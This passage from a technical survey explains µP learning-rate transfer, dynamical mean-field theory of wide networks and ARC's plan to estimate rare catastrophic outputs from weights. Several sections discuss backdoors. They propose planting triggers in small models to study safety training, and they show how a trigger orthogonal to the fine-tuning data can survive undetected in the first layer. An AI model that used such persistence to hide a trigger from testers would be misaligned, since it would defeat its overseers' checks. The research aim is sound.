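Their method of proof, Tensor Programs, treats a whole training run as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions applied neuron by neuron. A general theorem gives the distribution of the neurons' values after each step. Yang and Hu used the method to compute the exact infinite-width limit of Word2Vec, an early method of learning vectors for words from text. Under µP, the vectors for American cities and states separated into two groups, while under the NTK they stayed essentially random.

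### Why the rate falls as one over the width

Engineers train most language models with Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. Every weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step, whatever the size of its gradient.

A hidden layer has an $n \times n$ weight matrix $W$ and an input $x$ whose entries have size about 1. Neuron $i$ computes $\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$. At the start of training, the weights have random signs and size $1/\sqrt n$, so each term in the sum also has size about $1/\sqrt n$. The $n$ terms mostly cancel, and their sum has size about $\sqrt n \times 1/\sqrt n = 1$.

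An update behaves differently. The gradient for $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_i x_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the value of neuron $i$. Adam's first step keeps little more than the sign of this gradient, so it changes $W_{ij}$ by $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(x_j)$. If the network sees $x$ again, the value of neuron $i$ has changed by

$$-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{sign}(x_j)\,x_j = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_j|.$$

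Every term in the sum is positive, so nothing cancels and the change is about $n\eta$. Much of the alignment also holds for inputs that resemble $x$. The learning rate $\eta$ must fall as $1/n$ to keep the change the same at every width.

Suppose, for illustration, that the best rate at width 256 is 0.0032. One step then changes each neuron's value by about $256 \times 0.0032 \approx 0.8$. At width 8,192, the same rate would change it by about 26, far more than its original value of about 1. The network is 32 times wider, so we divide the rate by 32 to get 0.0001, which makes the change 0.8 again. If we treated the update as random, we would expect the change to grow only by a factor of $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$. Dividing the rate by 5.7 would leave the steps 5.7 times too large.

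It would be a mistake to divide every layer's rate by 32, however. A word embedding, the vector with which a language model represents a word at its input, does not sum over the width. With a rate 32 times lower it would learn 32 times more slowly, and in a very wide network it would hardly learn at all. µP therefore treats the layers differently:

| Weights | Initial variance under µP | Adam learning rate under µP | Change in the rate from width 256 to 8,192 |
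|---|---|---|---|
| Input (including word embeddings) | constant | constant | none |
| Hidden | proportional to $1/n$ | proportional to $1/n$ | divided by 32 |
| Output | proportional to $1/n^2$ | proportional to $1/n$ | divided by 32 |

Attention, which sets how much one token in a transformer influences another, needs a correction for the same reason. It scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of two vectors, which is a sum of $d$ products. Standard transformers divide this sum by $\sqrt d$, which keeps the typical score from growing with $d$ when the vectors are random. Training aligns the vectors, which makes the sum grow in proportion to $d$, so µP divides by $d$ instead.

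### The GPT-3 experiment

Yang, Hu and colleagues derived the rules for Adam and tested them in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). In small image classifiers with the standard scaling, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. Under µP, the best rate at width 128 was still the best at 8,192. In machine translation, settings copied from a model a quarter as wide made training diverge under the standard scaling but worked under µP.

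Microsoft Research's *µTransfer* describes its largest test, done with OpenAI. The target was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The researchers tuned the settings on a small model, called the proxy, with a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer than the target. They trained the proxy 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion, with random settings each time, and copied the best settings to the target.

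Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. The search used 3.3 trillion tokens to train models with 40 million parameters, while the target model had 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The search therefore used about 7% as much compute as the final training run.

The resulting model did better than the published GPT-3 of the same size on most tasks and about as well as the one with 13 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 72.0% without examples in the prompt, compared with 67.4% for the published model of its size and 70.9% for the larger one. It did worse than the published model of its size on some tasks, including LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where it scored 74.7% against 79.1% with a few examples in the prompt.

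The µP model differed from the original GPT-3 in more than its tuning. It used a different form of attention and a different schedule for lowering the learning rate. It also diverged repeatedly until the researchers switched to more precise arithmetic. They retrained GPT-3 with its original settings as a control, but mistakenly used the old form of attention. The control's loss on held-out text was 2.03, compared with 1.98 for the µP model, and it is unclear how much of that gap came from better tuning.

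Still, settings from the small proxy model trained the large model well, and the theory had specified in advance how each layer's learning rate should scale with width. This passes the prediction test, although the best rate at the small width had to be found by search. Simon and colleagues list this kind of transfer among the practical gains from theory so far.

### Depth, experts and new optimizers

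The 2022 rules properly handled only changes in width. Transfer across depth worked in some transformers and failed in others. Even where it worked, the best size for the initial weights shifted. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a rule that covers both width and depth.

A transformer with $L$ layers keeps a running vector $h$ for each token, and each layer adds something to it:

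$$h^{\ell+1} = h^{\ell} + L^{-\alpha}\,F_\ell(h^{\ell}).$$

The argument resembles the one for width. If the layers' contributions pointed in random directions, their sum would grow as $\sqrt L$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ would be enough to control it. If they align, the sum grows as $L$ and $\alpha$ has to be 1. Yang and colleagues had argued that 0.5 works best in practice and that no value of $\alpha$ allows true transfer across depth. Dey and colleagues trained models with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate stayed the same with $\alpha = 1$, but not with $\alpha = 0.5$ or the original µP. They also showed that when $\alpha$ is below 1, the layers of a very deep network approach the lazy regime.

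The rule with $\alpha = 1$ is called CompleteP. At 1.9 billion parameters, it reached the same loss as µP with 11.8% less computation for models of the best shape, and with 34.4% less for models with 179 layers. The benefit depends on the training setup, though. With the common compute-efficient choice of 20 training tokens per parameter, the loss was much less sensitive to the learning rate to begin with.

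Other extensions cover newer designs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites experiments on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. *Summer-22B* (2026) describes a video model whose optimizer confines the weights to a sphere, and reports that the best learning rates carried over from 30 million to 1 billion parameters. Based on experience, the team cut the rate in the intermediate layers by a further factor of ten for stability.

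Microsoft and OpenAI documented the 2022 experiment, but OpenAI's part in it doesn't show how the company sets learning rates for its current models. Cerebras, an AI chip maker whose researchers led the work on CompleteP, recommends µP to its users in *The Practitioner's Guide to the Maximal Update Parameterization*. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), researchers have validated µP on transformers with up to 6.7 billion parameters and studied it on ones with up to 10 billion.

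### Where transfer fails

Settings that prevent overfitting do not transfer well. Their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the network's size, and µP does not account for the data. *Tensor Programs V* therefore excludes dropout (randomly switching neurons off during training) and weight decay (pulling all weights towards zero) from the settings it transfers, and warns that the method may be insufficient for fine-tuning on small data sets.

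*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* cites findings that learning-rate transfer works mainly in the early stages of training, and that extending it further requires adjusting the weight decay. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that approximate particle physics calculations, found a clear instability when carrying the learning rate over to large networks.

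*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports a more awkward case. As the researchers widened a two-layer network under µP, the best learning rate settled towards about 0.1, then jumped abruptly at width 8,192. Tuning a single rate on networks up to width 4,096 would have given no warning of this. The researchers attribute the jump to the two layers needing different rates, so that the best shared rate can change abruptly when most of the learning shifts from one layer to the other. Dividing the second layer's rate by 50 largely removed the problem and lowered the loss.

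No general proof rules out such jumps. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) states that existing proofs cover only restricted settings, such as linear networks with frozen input and output layers. For general networks, Yaida showed that under µP the largest terms in the training equations do not depend on width, but smaller width-dependent terms can build up over a long run.

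Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a much smaller width than the network's performance does. If the proxy were wide enough to behave exactly like the target, there would be no point in training the target. *Tensor Programs V* observes that the best learning rate does settle at a smaller width, but does not explain why.

### Does the rule need the theory?

One can get a long way with a toy network. Take one hidden layer with no nonlinearity and a single training example with input 1 and label $y$, so that the output is $f = \frac1n\sum_j v_j u_j$. Write $e = f - y$ for the error. With µP's learning rates, a step of plain gradient descent replaces $u$ by $u - \eta e v$ and $v$ by $v - \eta e u$. Define $S = \frac1n\sum_j (u_j^2 + v_j^2)$. Multiplying out gives

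$$f_{\text{new}} = f - \eta e S + \eta^2 e^2 f, \qquad S_{\text{new}} = S - 4\eta e f + \eta^2 e^2 S.$$

Neither equation contains the width. The width affects only the starting point, where $S$ is close to 2 and $f$ is within about $1/\sqrt n$ of zero. The best $\eta$ is therefore the same for all sufficiently wide networks.

Trial and error can lead to rules similar to µP. Dey and colleagues mention empirical methods of normalizing layer outputs and learning rates that turn out to be consistent with it. Google's T5 models used one set of hyperparameters at sizes from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, while GPT-3 needed lower learning rates at larger sizes. *Tensor Programs V* suggests that this is partly because T5's optimizer scales each update to the size of the weights, which happens to bring the updates closer to the correct dependence on width. A sceptic can therefore fairly argue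 that engineers might have found µP without theorems about infinite networks.

The toy network leaves out the hardest part, however, which is the $n \times n$ matrices where random initial weights and aligned updates are combined. Its layers are what Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* calls vector-like, meaning that only one of their dimensions grows with width. In an $n \times n$ matrix, it is not obvious that the initial weights keep cancelling once training begins, because the signals that train the network pass backwards through the same matrix, and the values entering it come to depend on it. For example, if the input to $W$ is $W^\top\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, each entry of $WW^\top\mathbf{1}$ has an average of 1 instead of 0, so the cancellation is incomplete. The entries still have size about 1, and Tensor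 Programs proves that this holds in general, provided the number of training steps does not grow with the width.

Finding the rules by experiment is also hard because the settings interact. If the output layer has the wrong scaling, the best learning rate for the hidden layers shifts to compensate, and an engineer who fits a curve to that shift will learn the wrong rule. The theory instead specifies all the scalings together. It has been less successful on depth, where theorists disagreed about $\alpha$ until experiments settled the matter.

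*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* argues instead that at least one tradition in the field has made cumulative progress and predictions that practice confirmed. Its author had remembered µP as the invention of one brilliant person with a toy model, but reconsidered after reading the earlier work on signal propagation. That work already contained special cases of the main theorem of Tensor Programs, which grew out of it. The argument seems right to me as history, but it supports the theory's value to engineers, which is separate from its value to alignment.

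### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

In the comments on the same post, one reader doubted that µP could lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, and the author agreed that µP by itself is not relevant. µP's most direct effect is to make training cheaper, which helps safety researchers with small budgets but helps everyone who builds more capable models at least as much.

A less direct use of µP might be to make small models better substitutes for large ones. Researchers often run safety experiments on small models because large ones are expensive or unavailable, and the results are of little use if the two behave differently. In *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) describe evidence that µP makes small and large models behave more alike. They and their colleagues trained image classifiers and language models at several widths. Beyond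 a certain width, the loss curves began to coincide, as did the networks' outputs on individual test examples. An image classifier's internal representations also matched across widths.

The match between narrow and wide models has limits. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks with different random initializations still gave worse results than a single wider network. A narrow model therefore differs systematically from a wide one, and the differences could include an ability or a failure that only the wide one has. The experiments measured losses, outputs and representations, but did not test whether a model deceives or hides a backdoor. A direct test would be to plant the same backdoor in µP models of several widths, give them all the same safety training, and check whether the backdoor survives equally often at each width.

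A similar approach has worked for training failures. While training transformers of width 8,192, Yang, Hu and colleagues found that some settings made the loss diverge partway through. They reproduced the divergence by translating those settings to a model of width 256. From the small model's activations, they found that the attention scores were blowing up, and they later confirmed the same cause in the large model. They also reproduced the instability of a 6-billion-parameter language model in one with 100 million parameters. A safety researcher would want to follow the same procedure for a hidden trigger, though a trigger is much harder to recognize than an unstable training run.

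µP can also serve as an experimental control. *LpWM* (2026), a study of models that learn to predict their environment, compares networks of different widths and uses µP so that a badly tuned learning rate does not distort the comparison. The same problem arises in safety research. If a larger model turns out to be more deceptive than a smaller one, its size may be responsible, or one of the two may simply have had a poorly chosen learning rate.

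Engineers sometimes train several copies of a network from different random starts and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. This check may be less reliable for wide networks under µP. Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Microsoft Research, points out that training follows a deterministic path in the feature-learning limit, so different random starts no longer produce disagreement. Copies of a very wide model could therefore agree on a wrong answer.

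## Dynamical mean-field theory of how features change in training

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) lets theorists calculate the deterministic path that a very wide network follows under µP without training the network. Physicists developed DMFT around 1980 to study spin glasses, and *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) adapted it to deep networks that learn features. The paper's equations reproduce the infinite-width limit that Yang and Hu had found with Tensor Programs, but describe it through kernels, so one can track how similar the hidden representations of two inputs are throughout training.

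### Replacing the network by one neuron

Take a network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{r\,n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,\phi(h_j(x)), \qquad h_j(x) = \frac{w_j\cdot x}{\sqrt D},$$

where $x$ has $D$ coordinates and every weight starts as an independent draw from a standard bell curve. The number $r$ sets the richness of training. Near zero it gives the lazy regime, and the features change more as it grows. (The literature writes it $\gamma_0$.) Gradient descent then fits $N$ examples in very small steps, with a learning rate proportional to $r^2 n$. Write $\Delta_i = y_i - f(x_i)$ for the error on example $i$.

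The first step is to fix the initial weights. Physicists call randomness of this kind, which stays fixed while the system moves, quenched disorder. Everything after it is deterministic, and differentiating the network gives two equations for each neuron:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = r\sum_i \Delta_i\,\phi(h(x_i)), \qquad \frac{dh(x)}{dt} = r\sum_i \Delta_i\,v\,\phi'(h(x_i))\,\frac{x\cdot x_i}{D}.$$

The first equation makes a neuron's output weight grow if the neuron is active on examples where the network's output is too low. The second changes the neuron's response to an input $x$ if $x$ resembles training examples that still have an error, and changes it faster if the neuron has a large output weight. Neither equation contains the weights of any other neuron. The neurons influence one another only through the errors $\Delta_i$, which are the same for all of them, and this shared influence is the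 "mean field".

The errors in turn obey

$$\frac{d\Delta_i}{dt} = -\sum_k \Big[\Phi(x_i,x_k) + G(x_i,x_k)\,\frac{x_i\cdot x_k}{D}\Big]\Delta_k .$$

The feature kernel $\Phi(x,x')$ is the average of $\phi(h(x))\,\phi(h(x'))$ over the neurons, which measures how similar the hidden representations of two inputs are. The gradient kernel $G(x,x')$ is the average of $v^2\phi'(h(x))\,\phi'(h(x'))$, which measures how similarly the outputs for the two inputs respond to changes in the hidden layer. The whole bracket is the NTK, which now changes during training.

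As the width $n$ goes to infinity, an average over $n$ neurons becomes an average over the random starting values of a single typical neuron, whose $v$ starts as a standard Gaussian and whose $h$ starts as a Gaussian with covariance $x\cdot x'/D$. The equations are now closed, because the kernels determine the errors, the errors drive the typical neuron, and averaging over that neuron must give back the same kernels. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) explains that at finite width, the probability of a set of kernels $q$ is proportional to $e^{nS(q)}$, where $S$ does not depend on $n$. The kernels of a wide network therefore typically lie within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the DMFT solution.

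The mean-field limits of 2018 describe the same network differently. They follow the density $\rho$ of neurons over all possible weights, which flows like a fluid:

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot(\rho\,u), \qquad u = r\sum_i\Delta_i\,\nabla\big[v\,\phi(w\cdot x_i/\sqrt D)\big].$$

The velocity $u$ depends on $\rho$ through the errors, so the equation is nonlinear. Adding weight decay and noise turns it into a nonlinear Fokker–Planck equation. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) studies this equation as steepest descent among distributions, where the distance between two distributions depends on how far the neurons must move to turn one into the other.

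### A case with a solution on paper

Suppose $\phi$ is the identity, and there is one training example with $x\cdot x/D = 1$ and label $y$. The bracket then reduces to $S$, the average of $h^2+v^2$, the same quantity that appeared in the toy network for µP. It starts at 2, and

$$\frac{df}{dt} = S\,(y-f), \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = 4r^2 f\,(y-f).$$

Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives $S = 2\sqrt{1+r^2f^2}$. With $r=0$, the kernel stays at 2 and the error decays exponentially, as in the lazy regime. With $r=10$ and $y=1$, the kernel grows to about 20, so learning speeds up as it proceeds. Bordelon and Pehlevan obtain the same formula for many examples with perpendicular inputs, in which case the hidden kernel grows only in the direction of the labels.

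This acceleration can even change a scaling exponent, as Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan showed in 2024. Suppose the error would fall as $t^{-p}$ with a fixed kernel. A rich linear network learns at a speed proportional to the size of the weights it has already learned. If $p<1$, that size grows as $\tau^{(1-p)/2}$, where $\tau$ is the time a fixed kernel would have needed to reach the same error. Solving $d\tau/dt\propto\tau^{(1-p)/2}$ gives an error that falls as $t^{-2p/(1+p)}$. For $p = 0.25$ the exponent becomes 0.4, so halving the error requires training for 5.7 times as long instead of 16 times. If $p>1$, the weights stay bounded and the exponent doesn't change, so feature learning improves the exponent only for targets that are hard for the initial kernel.

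### Why deeper networks have memory

With more than one hidden layer, the activations pass up through a weight matrix $W$ and the training signals pass down through its transpose. As the product $WW^\top\mathbf 1$ showed, the two do not average out separately. In a middle layer, the typical neuron obeys

$$h(x,t) = u(x,t) + r\int_0^t\! ds \sum_i\big[A(x,x_i;t,s) + \Delta_i(s)\,\Phi(x,x_i;t,s)\big]\,g(x_i,s).$$

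The first term, $u$, is the random input that arrives through the initial weights. It is Gaussian, and its covariance is the feature kernel of the layer below. The term with $\Phi$ adds up the effect of all weight changes so far by comparing activity at time $t$ with activity at each earlier time $s$. The factor $g$ is the training signal that reached the neuron at time $s$.

$A$ is a response function that measures how much the activity of the layer below at time $t$ would shift after a small change to that layer's training signal at time $s$. It arises because the neuron's own past signal travels down through $W^\top$, alters the layer below, and returns through $W$. A network with one hidden layer has no such feedback because the layer below consists of fixed inputs. A second equation, with its own response function, describes the training signals.

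### What a solution costs

For one hidden layer, a computer can draw starting values for a few thousand typical neurons and step them forward together, recomputing the averages each time. These neurons obey exactly the same equations as the neurons of a real network of that size, so agreement between theory and experiment mainly confirms that the experimental network was wide enough.

For deeper networks, the calculation differs from training a network. Bordelon and Pehlevan's solver starts from a guess at the kernels and draws random inputs $u$ with the covariance they imply. It solves the neuron's equation for each draw over all of training, then averages the results to get new kernels. It mixes 60% of the new estimate with 40% of the old and repeats. A network with three hidden layers took about 15 rounds. Deep linear networks need no sampling, since their kernels satisfy ordinary matrix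 equations.

Huang and Deng point out that such schemes solve the infinite-width dynamics without building a large network. However, they need a lot of memory and computing time, because the kernels compare every pair of examples at every pair of times. With $T$ time points, each kernel is an $NT\times NT$ matrix, so memory grows as $N^2T^2$ and computing time as $N^3T^3$. Ten examples and 100 time points give a matrix with a million entries, which is easy to handle. A thousand examples and 1,000 time points give a trillion entries, or about 4 terabytes for each kernel in each layer. Training a network takes time proportional to $Nn^2T$, and Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate that DMFT is faster only if $n$ is much larger than $NT$. For any realistic training run, solving the DMFT equations therefore takes far more computation than training the network.

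Treating the training inputs as random too makes the equations much smaller. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version of DMFT whose complexity doesn't grow with the number of examples or the input dimension. This version requires the inputs to follow a simple distribution, which photographs and text do not. *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (2026) extends DMFT to models that learn the motion of another system. It also cites a solution for two-layer networks in which both feature learning and overfitting occur, at separate stages of training when the models are large.

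### The tests of 2022

In their most direct test, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained a network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons on ten images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The theory matched the loss curve, the distribution of the neurons' values before and after training, and the kernels of every layer. When they varied the width, the agreement became nearly perfect at about 500 neurons.

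They also compared DMFT with two approximations that take less computation, using a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and 100 training examples. One approximation treated $W$ and $W^\top$ as independent, which removes the echo, and the other added small corrections to the lazy regime. Both worked for small $r$ but failed at $r=1$, where DMFT stayed accurate.

In a third experiment, closer to practice, they trained convolutional networks, the usual design for images, with 250 and 500 channels to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. The setup was too large for the solver, so they tested only the theory's prediction that networks of different widths behave alike if $r$ is the same. The loss curves largely coincided, although in a deeper version the kernels of the later layers differed more between widths.

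The first experiment partly meets the prediction test, because the theory had no constants to fit and was tested on real images, but it used only ten images. The derivation also assumes that the amount of data and the training time stay fixed as the width grows. Language models are far from that limit. The µP version of GPT-3, for example, trained on about 70 million tokens per unit of width.

### Very deep and recurrent networks

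Bordelon and Pehlevan concede that their derivation uses heuristic methods from physics. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, rigorously treat a limit in which the depth $L$ grows as well as the width. They study residual networks, which add up their layers' contributions as transformers do, and use the factor $1/\sqrt L$ that Yang and colleagues favoured. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (2026), an introduction to DMFT, shows that this factor also keeps deep linear residual networks stable.

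Yao and colleagues prove that the echo remains at infinite width once training begins, but that each layer's share of it shrinks as $1/L^2$. Each layer's share of the main effect of training shrinks only as $1/L$. Summed over $L$ layers, the main effect stays finite and the echo disappears as $L$ grows, which removes the hardest part of the equations.

They checked this on CIFAR-10 with networks of width 128 by giving the backward pass an independent random copy of the initial weights. These networks trained almost exactly like ordinary ones, even at moderate depth, but only with the factor $1/\sqrt L$. The theorem covers residual layers with a single weight matrix, while a transformer's blocks contain several.

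*Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applies DMFT to networks whose neurons feed back into one another. Such a network can start out chaotic, and slow learning strengthens a feedback signal that eventually makes it stable. The theory gives the critical feedback strength and the point in training when the network reaches it. Addressing the worry about sudden abilities requires this kind of prediction of when an abrupt change will occur, though the change here is in the network's stability rather than its abilities.

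### Priors that let features change

A Bayesian learner starts from a Gaussian prior over the weights and favours settings that fit the data. How far its hidden layer adapts depends on how the output scales with width. Suppose the width is $n = 10{,}000$ and the output has to rise by 1. Shifting a weight by $a$ lowers the log prior probability by $a^2/2$. If the output is a sum divided by $\sqrt n$, shifting each output weight by 0.01 is enough, as in the lazy regime, and lowers the log prior probability by only 0.5 in total. Turning all the hidden neurons towards a useful direction would lower it by thousands, so they keep their prior distribution and the learner uses a fixed kernel. If the output is a sum divided by $n$, each output weight has to shift by about 1, which lowers the log prior probability by 5,000 in total. Turning the hidden neurons is now worthwhile because the output weights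 then need to shift less.

The scaling therefore determines which functions the network can learn from few examples. Under the first scaling, the number of examples limits how many of the kernel's components the network can learn, so a cubic function of one direction in 100 dimensions takes roughly 170,000 examples, about one for each cubic component. Under the second scaling, the neurons can learn the direction that the function depends on.

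Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, work out the second case, with a data term that also grows in proportion to $n$. For noiseless labels, their equations give the typical neuron's values $h$ on the training inputs the density

$$p(h)\propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac12 h^\top K_x^{-1}h + \tfrac{r^2}{2}\big(a\cdot\phi(h)\big)^2\Big), \qquad a = \Phi^{-1}y,$$

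where $K_x$ holds the values of $x\cdot x'/D$. The first term is the prior. The second favours neurons whose activity lines up with the labels, and the kernel $\Phi$ must equal the average of $\phi(h)\phi(h)^\top$ under this same density.

For the linear network with one example and $ry=1$, this condition becomes $\Phi^2-\Phi-1=0$, so $\Phi\approx1.62$. Gradient descent ends at $\Phi=\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The Bayesian learner and gradient descent both fit the example perfectly, but with different hidden representations. This is a small instance of the gap between the two that weakens the argument from singular learning theory.

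Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, compared a Bayesian mean-field theory with two-layer networks of width 512 trained by gradient descent with added noise, which samples from the Bayesian posterior. The task was sparse parity, in which the label is the product of a few of the input's coordinates. The neurons showed no preference for these coordinates until the number of examples passed a critical value, above which they aligned with them abruptly. The theory roughly predicted this value, but past it the real networks improved much faster than the theory predicted.

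Göring and colleagues attribute the difference to competition among neurons. A neuron that happens to start better aligned receives larger updates, and as it improves, it reduces the error that the other neurons could have learned from. A few neurons therefore specialize while the rest stay near their starting values. A theory in which every neuron follows the same simple average misses this. They restored the effect by giving each input coordinate its own adjustable variance in the prior, and the theory then matched the learning curves across data-set sizes and noise levels. They added this mechanism after seeing the simpler theory fail, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand.

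### What pretraining leaves for the next task

Lauditi and colleagues also use DMFT to study transfer learning, in which a network trains on one task and then on another. With one hidden layer and richness $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two tasks, a neuron's response at time $t$ during the second task is

$$h(x,t) = h(x,0) + r_1\!\int_0^{t_1}\!\!ds\sum_{i\in 1}\Delta_i\,g_i\,\frac{x\cdot x_i}{D} + r_2\!\int_{t_1}^{t}\!\!ds\sum_{i\in 2}\Delta_i\,g_i\,\frac{x\cdot x_i}{D},$$

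with $g_i = v\,\phi'(h(x_i))$. The first integral is what pretraining left behind. The second task adds to it but does not erase it. In the limit $r_2\to0$ the second integral vanishes, the hidden layer keeps its pretrained features, and the second task only learns how to use them.

That limit has an exact solution for linear networks. Let each task's label depend on one direction in the input, let the two directions have overlap $\alpha$, and suppose pretraining data are unlimited. Pretraining multiplies the kernel's eigenvalue in the first task's direction by $1+\chi$, with $\chi = \sqrt{1+r_1^2}-1$. After $N_2=\nu D$ examples of the second task, with $\nu<1$, their formula for the test error simplifies to

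$$(1-\nu)\Big[1-\alpha^2+\frac{\alpha^2}{(1+\chi\nu)^2}\Big].$$

The kernel formula for learning curves gives the same result. Pretraining reduces only the error in the part of the second task that it shares with the first. For $\nu=0.2$ the errors are:

| Richness of pretraining, $r_1$ | Overlap 0.3 | Overlap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feature learning) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

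In this setting pretraining never does harm. With limited pretraining data, however, the network also amplifies a direction that only reflects noise in the sample, and it can end up worse than a network trained from scratch. Extremely rich pretraining collapses the features to a single direction. If that direction is the first task's, the error stays at $1-\alpha^2$ no matter how many examples of the second task follow. When the overlap $\alpha$ is 0.8, the error is 0.36, and a network trained from scratch does better once $\nu$ exceeds 0.64.

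Lauditi and colleagues tested the nonlinear theory on ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 20,000 neurons. Pretraining on a linear function helped the network learn a quadratic one. In this experiment, a larger $r_2$ sped up early learning of the quadratic function but made the network forget more of the linear one, and an intermediate value did best on both. Pretraining on a fifth-degree polynomial did not help with a second-degree one, even though the relevant directions had an overlap of 0.8. On CIFAR-10, pretraining on 10,000 images from two classes lowered the test loss on two other classes, for which the network had only 200 images.

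### A hidden trigger in the equations

Safety training is also a second task, and its designers want to know whether it removes what the model learned in pretraining or only hides it. Lauditi and colleagues did not apply their theory to this question, and none of the other DMFT studies here addressed a safety question. Their experiments used photographs and artificial functions, with fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, but no language models. By the use test, DMFT has so far contributed nothing to alignment.

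The equation for $h$ gives a partial answer for one hidden layer, though. Suppose a backdoor's trigger adds a fixed pattern $\delta$ to the input, and $\delta$ is perpendicular to every fine-tuning input $x_i$. A neuron's response to the pattern is $w\cdot\delta/\sqrt D$, and training on $x_i$ changes it in proportion to $\delta\cdot x_i$, which is zero. Fine-tuning therefore leaves every neuron's response to the pattern unchanged, however rich or long the training is, unless weight decay shrinks the weights.

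The backdoor may still stop working, because fine-tuning changes the output weights and the neurons' responses to the rest of the input. A tester who saw only normal outputs could then wrongly conclude that the network no longer detected the trigger, when the first layer still did. Detection in deeper layers is not guaranteed to survive fine-tuning, because their inputs are hidden representations, where a triggered input can share directions with the fine-tuning data. The DMFT equations give the output for any input, including a triggered one, so a theorist could calculate how much fine-tuning would disable a planted backdoor and compare the answer with a small trained network.

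## Estimating a network's average and rare outputs from its weights

A theorist has to know a backdoor's trigger to calculate how fine-tuning affects the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know of any trigger can still ask how often a model would do something harmful over all the inputs it might receive. Random testing estimates this rate poorly when the harm is rare, so ARC hopes to calculate it from the weights instead. Its first results rely on the mathematics of wide networks.

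ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the plan behind this work. Developers would build a "catastrophe detector", a program that takes a model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They would search for kinds of input on which the detector's average output is high, and train the model to bring that average down. A model more capable than the detector might produce catastrophic outputs that the detector scores as 0, which is a separate problem. Even with a perfect detector, estimating the average by sampling would take far too long if catastrophes were rare.

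Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the model's structure makes them independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs to find one case, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total. Real models won't divide so neatly into independent conditions, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand the structure that matters. It wants a formal description, perhaps as large as the network and just as unreadable, that an algorithm can use to make the estimate.

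### One set of weights, many inputs

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) begins with untrained networks. Each is a multilayer perceptron with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ ReLU neurons, no biases, and random weights of variance $2/n$. Each input consists of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The task is to estimate each output's average over this distribution, given the weights.

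Wu and colleagues keep the weights fixed and average over the inputs, which physicists call a quenched average. They average over random weights only afterwards, to score their estimates. The Gaussian-process limit of a wide network instead averages the output over random weights, which gives zero for every input and so doesn't help predict any one network.

The first layer is easy. Neuron $i$ computes $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, which is exactly Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sum_j W_{ij}^2$, or about 2. The average of $\max(0,z)$ for such a variable is

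$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = \frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.56.$$

Its mean square is 1, so its variance is $1 - 0.56^2 \approx 0.68$.

The neurons first differ in the second layer, because each one's mean depends on its own weights. Neuron $i$ has mean $\sum_j W_{ij}\times 0.56$, which is typically about 0.8 in size, with either sign. Its variance is about $2\times0.68 = 1.36$. If we treat it as Gaussian, its average ReLU output is 0.97 when the mean is $+0.8$ and 0.17 when the mean is $-0.8$. Repeating these two steps layer by layer gives an estimate of the network's average output without running it on any input.

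This calculation is exact for a single hidden layer. With more layers it is an approximation, because a neuron in the second layer adds up ReLU outputs that are skewed and slightly correlated, so the total is not quite Gaussian.

### Cumulant propagation

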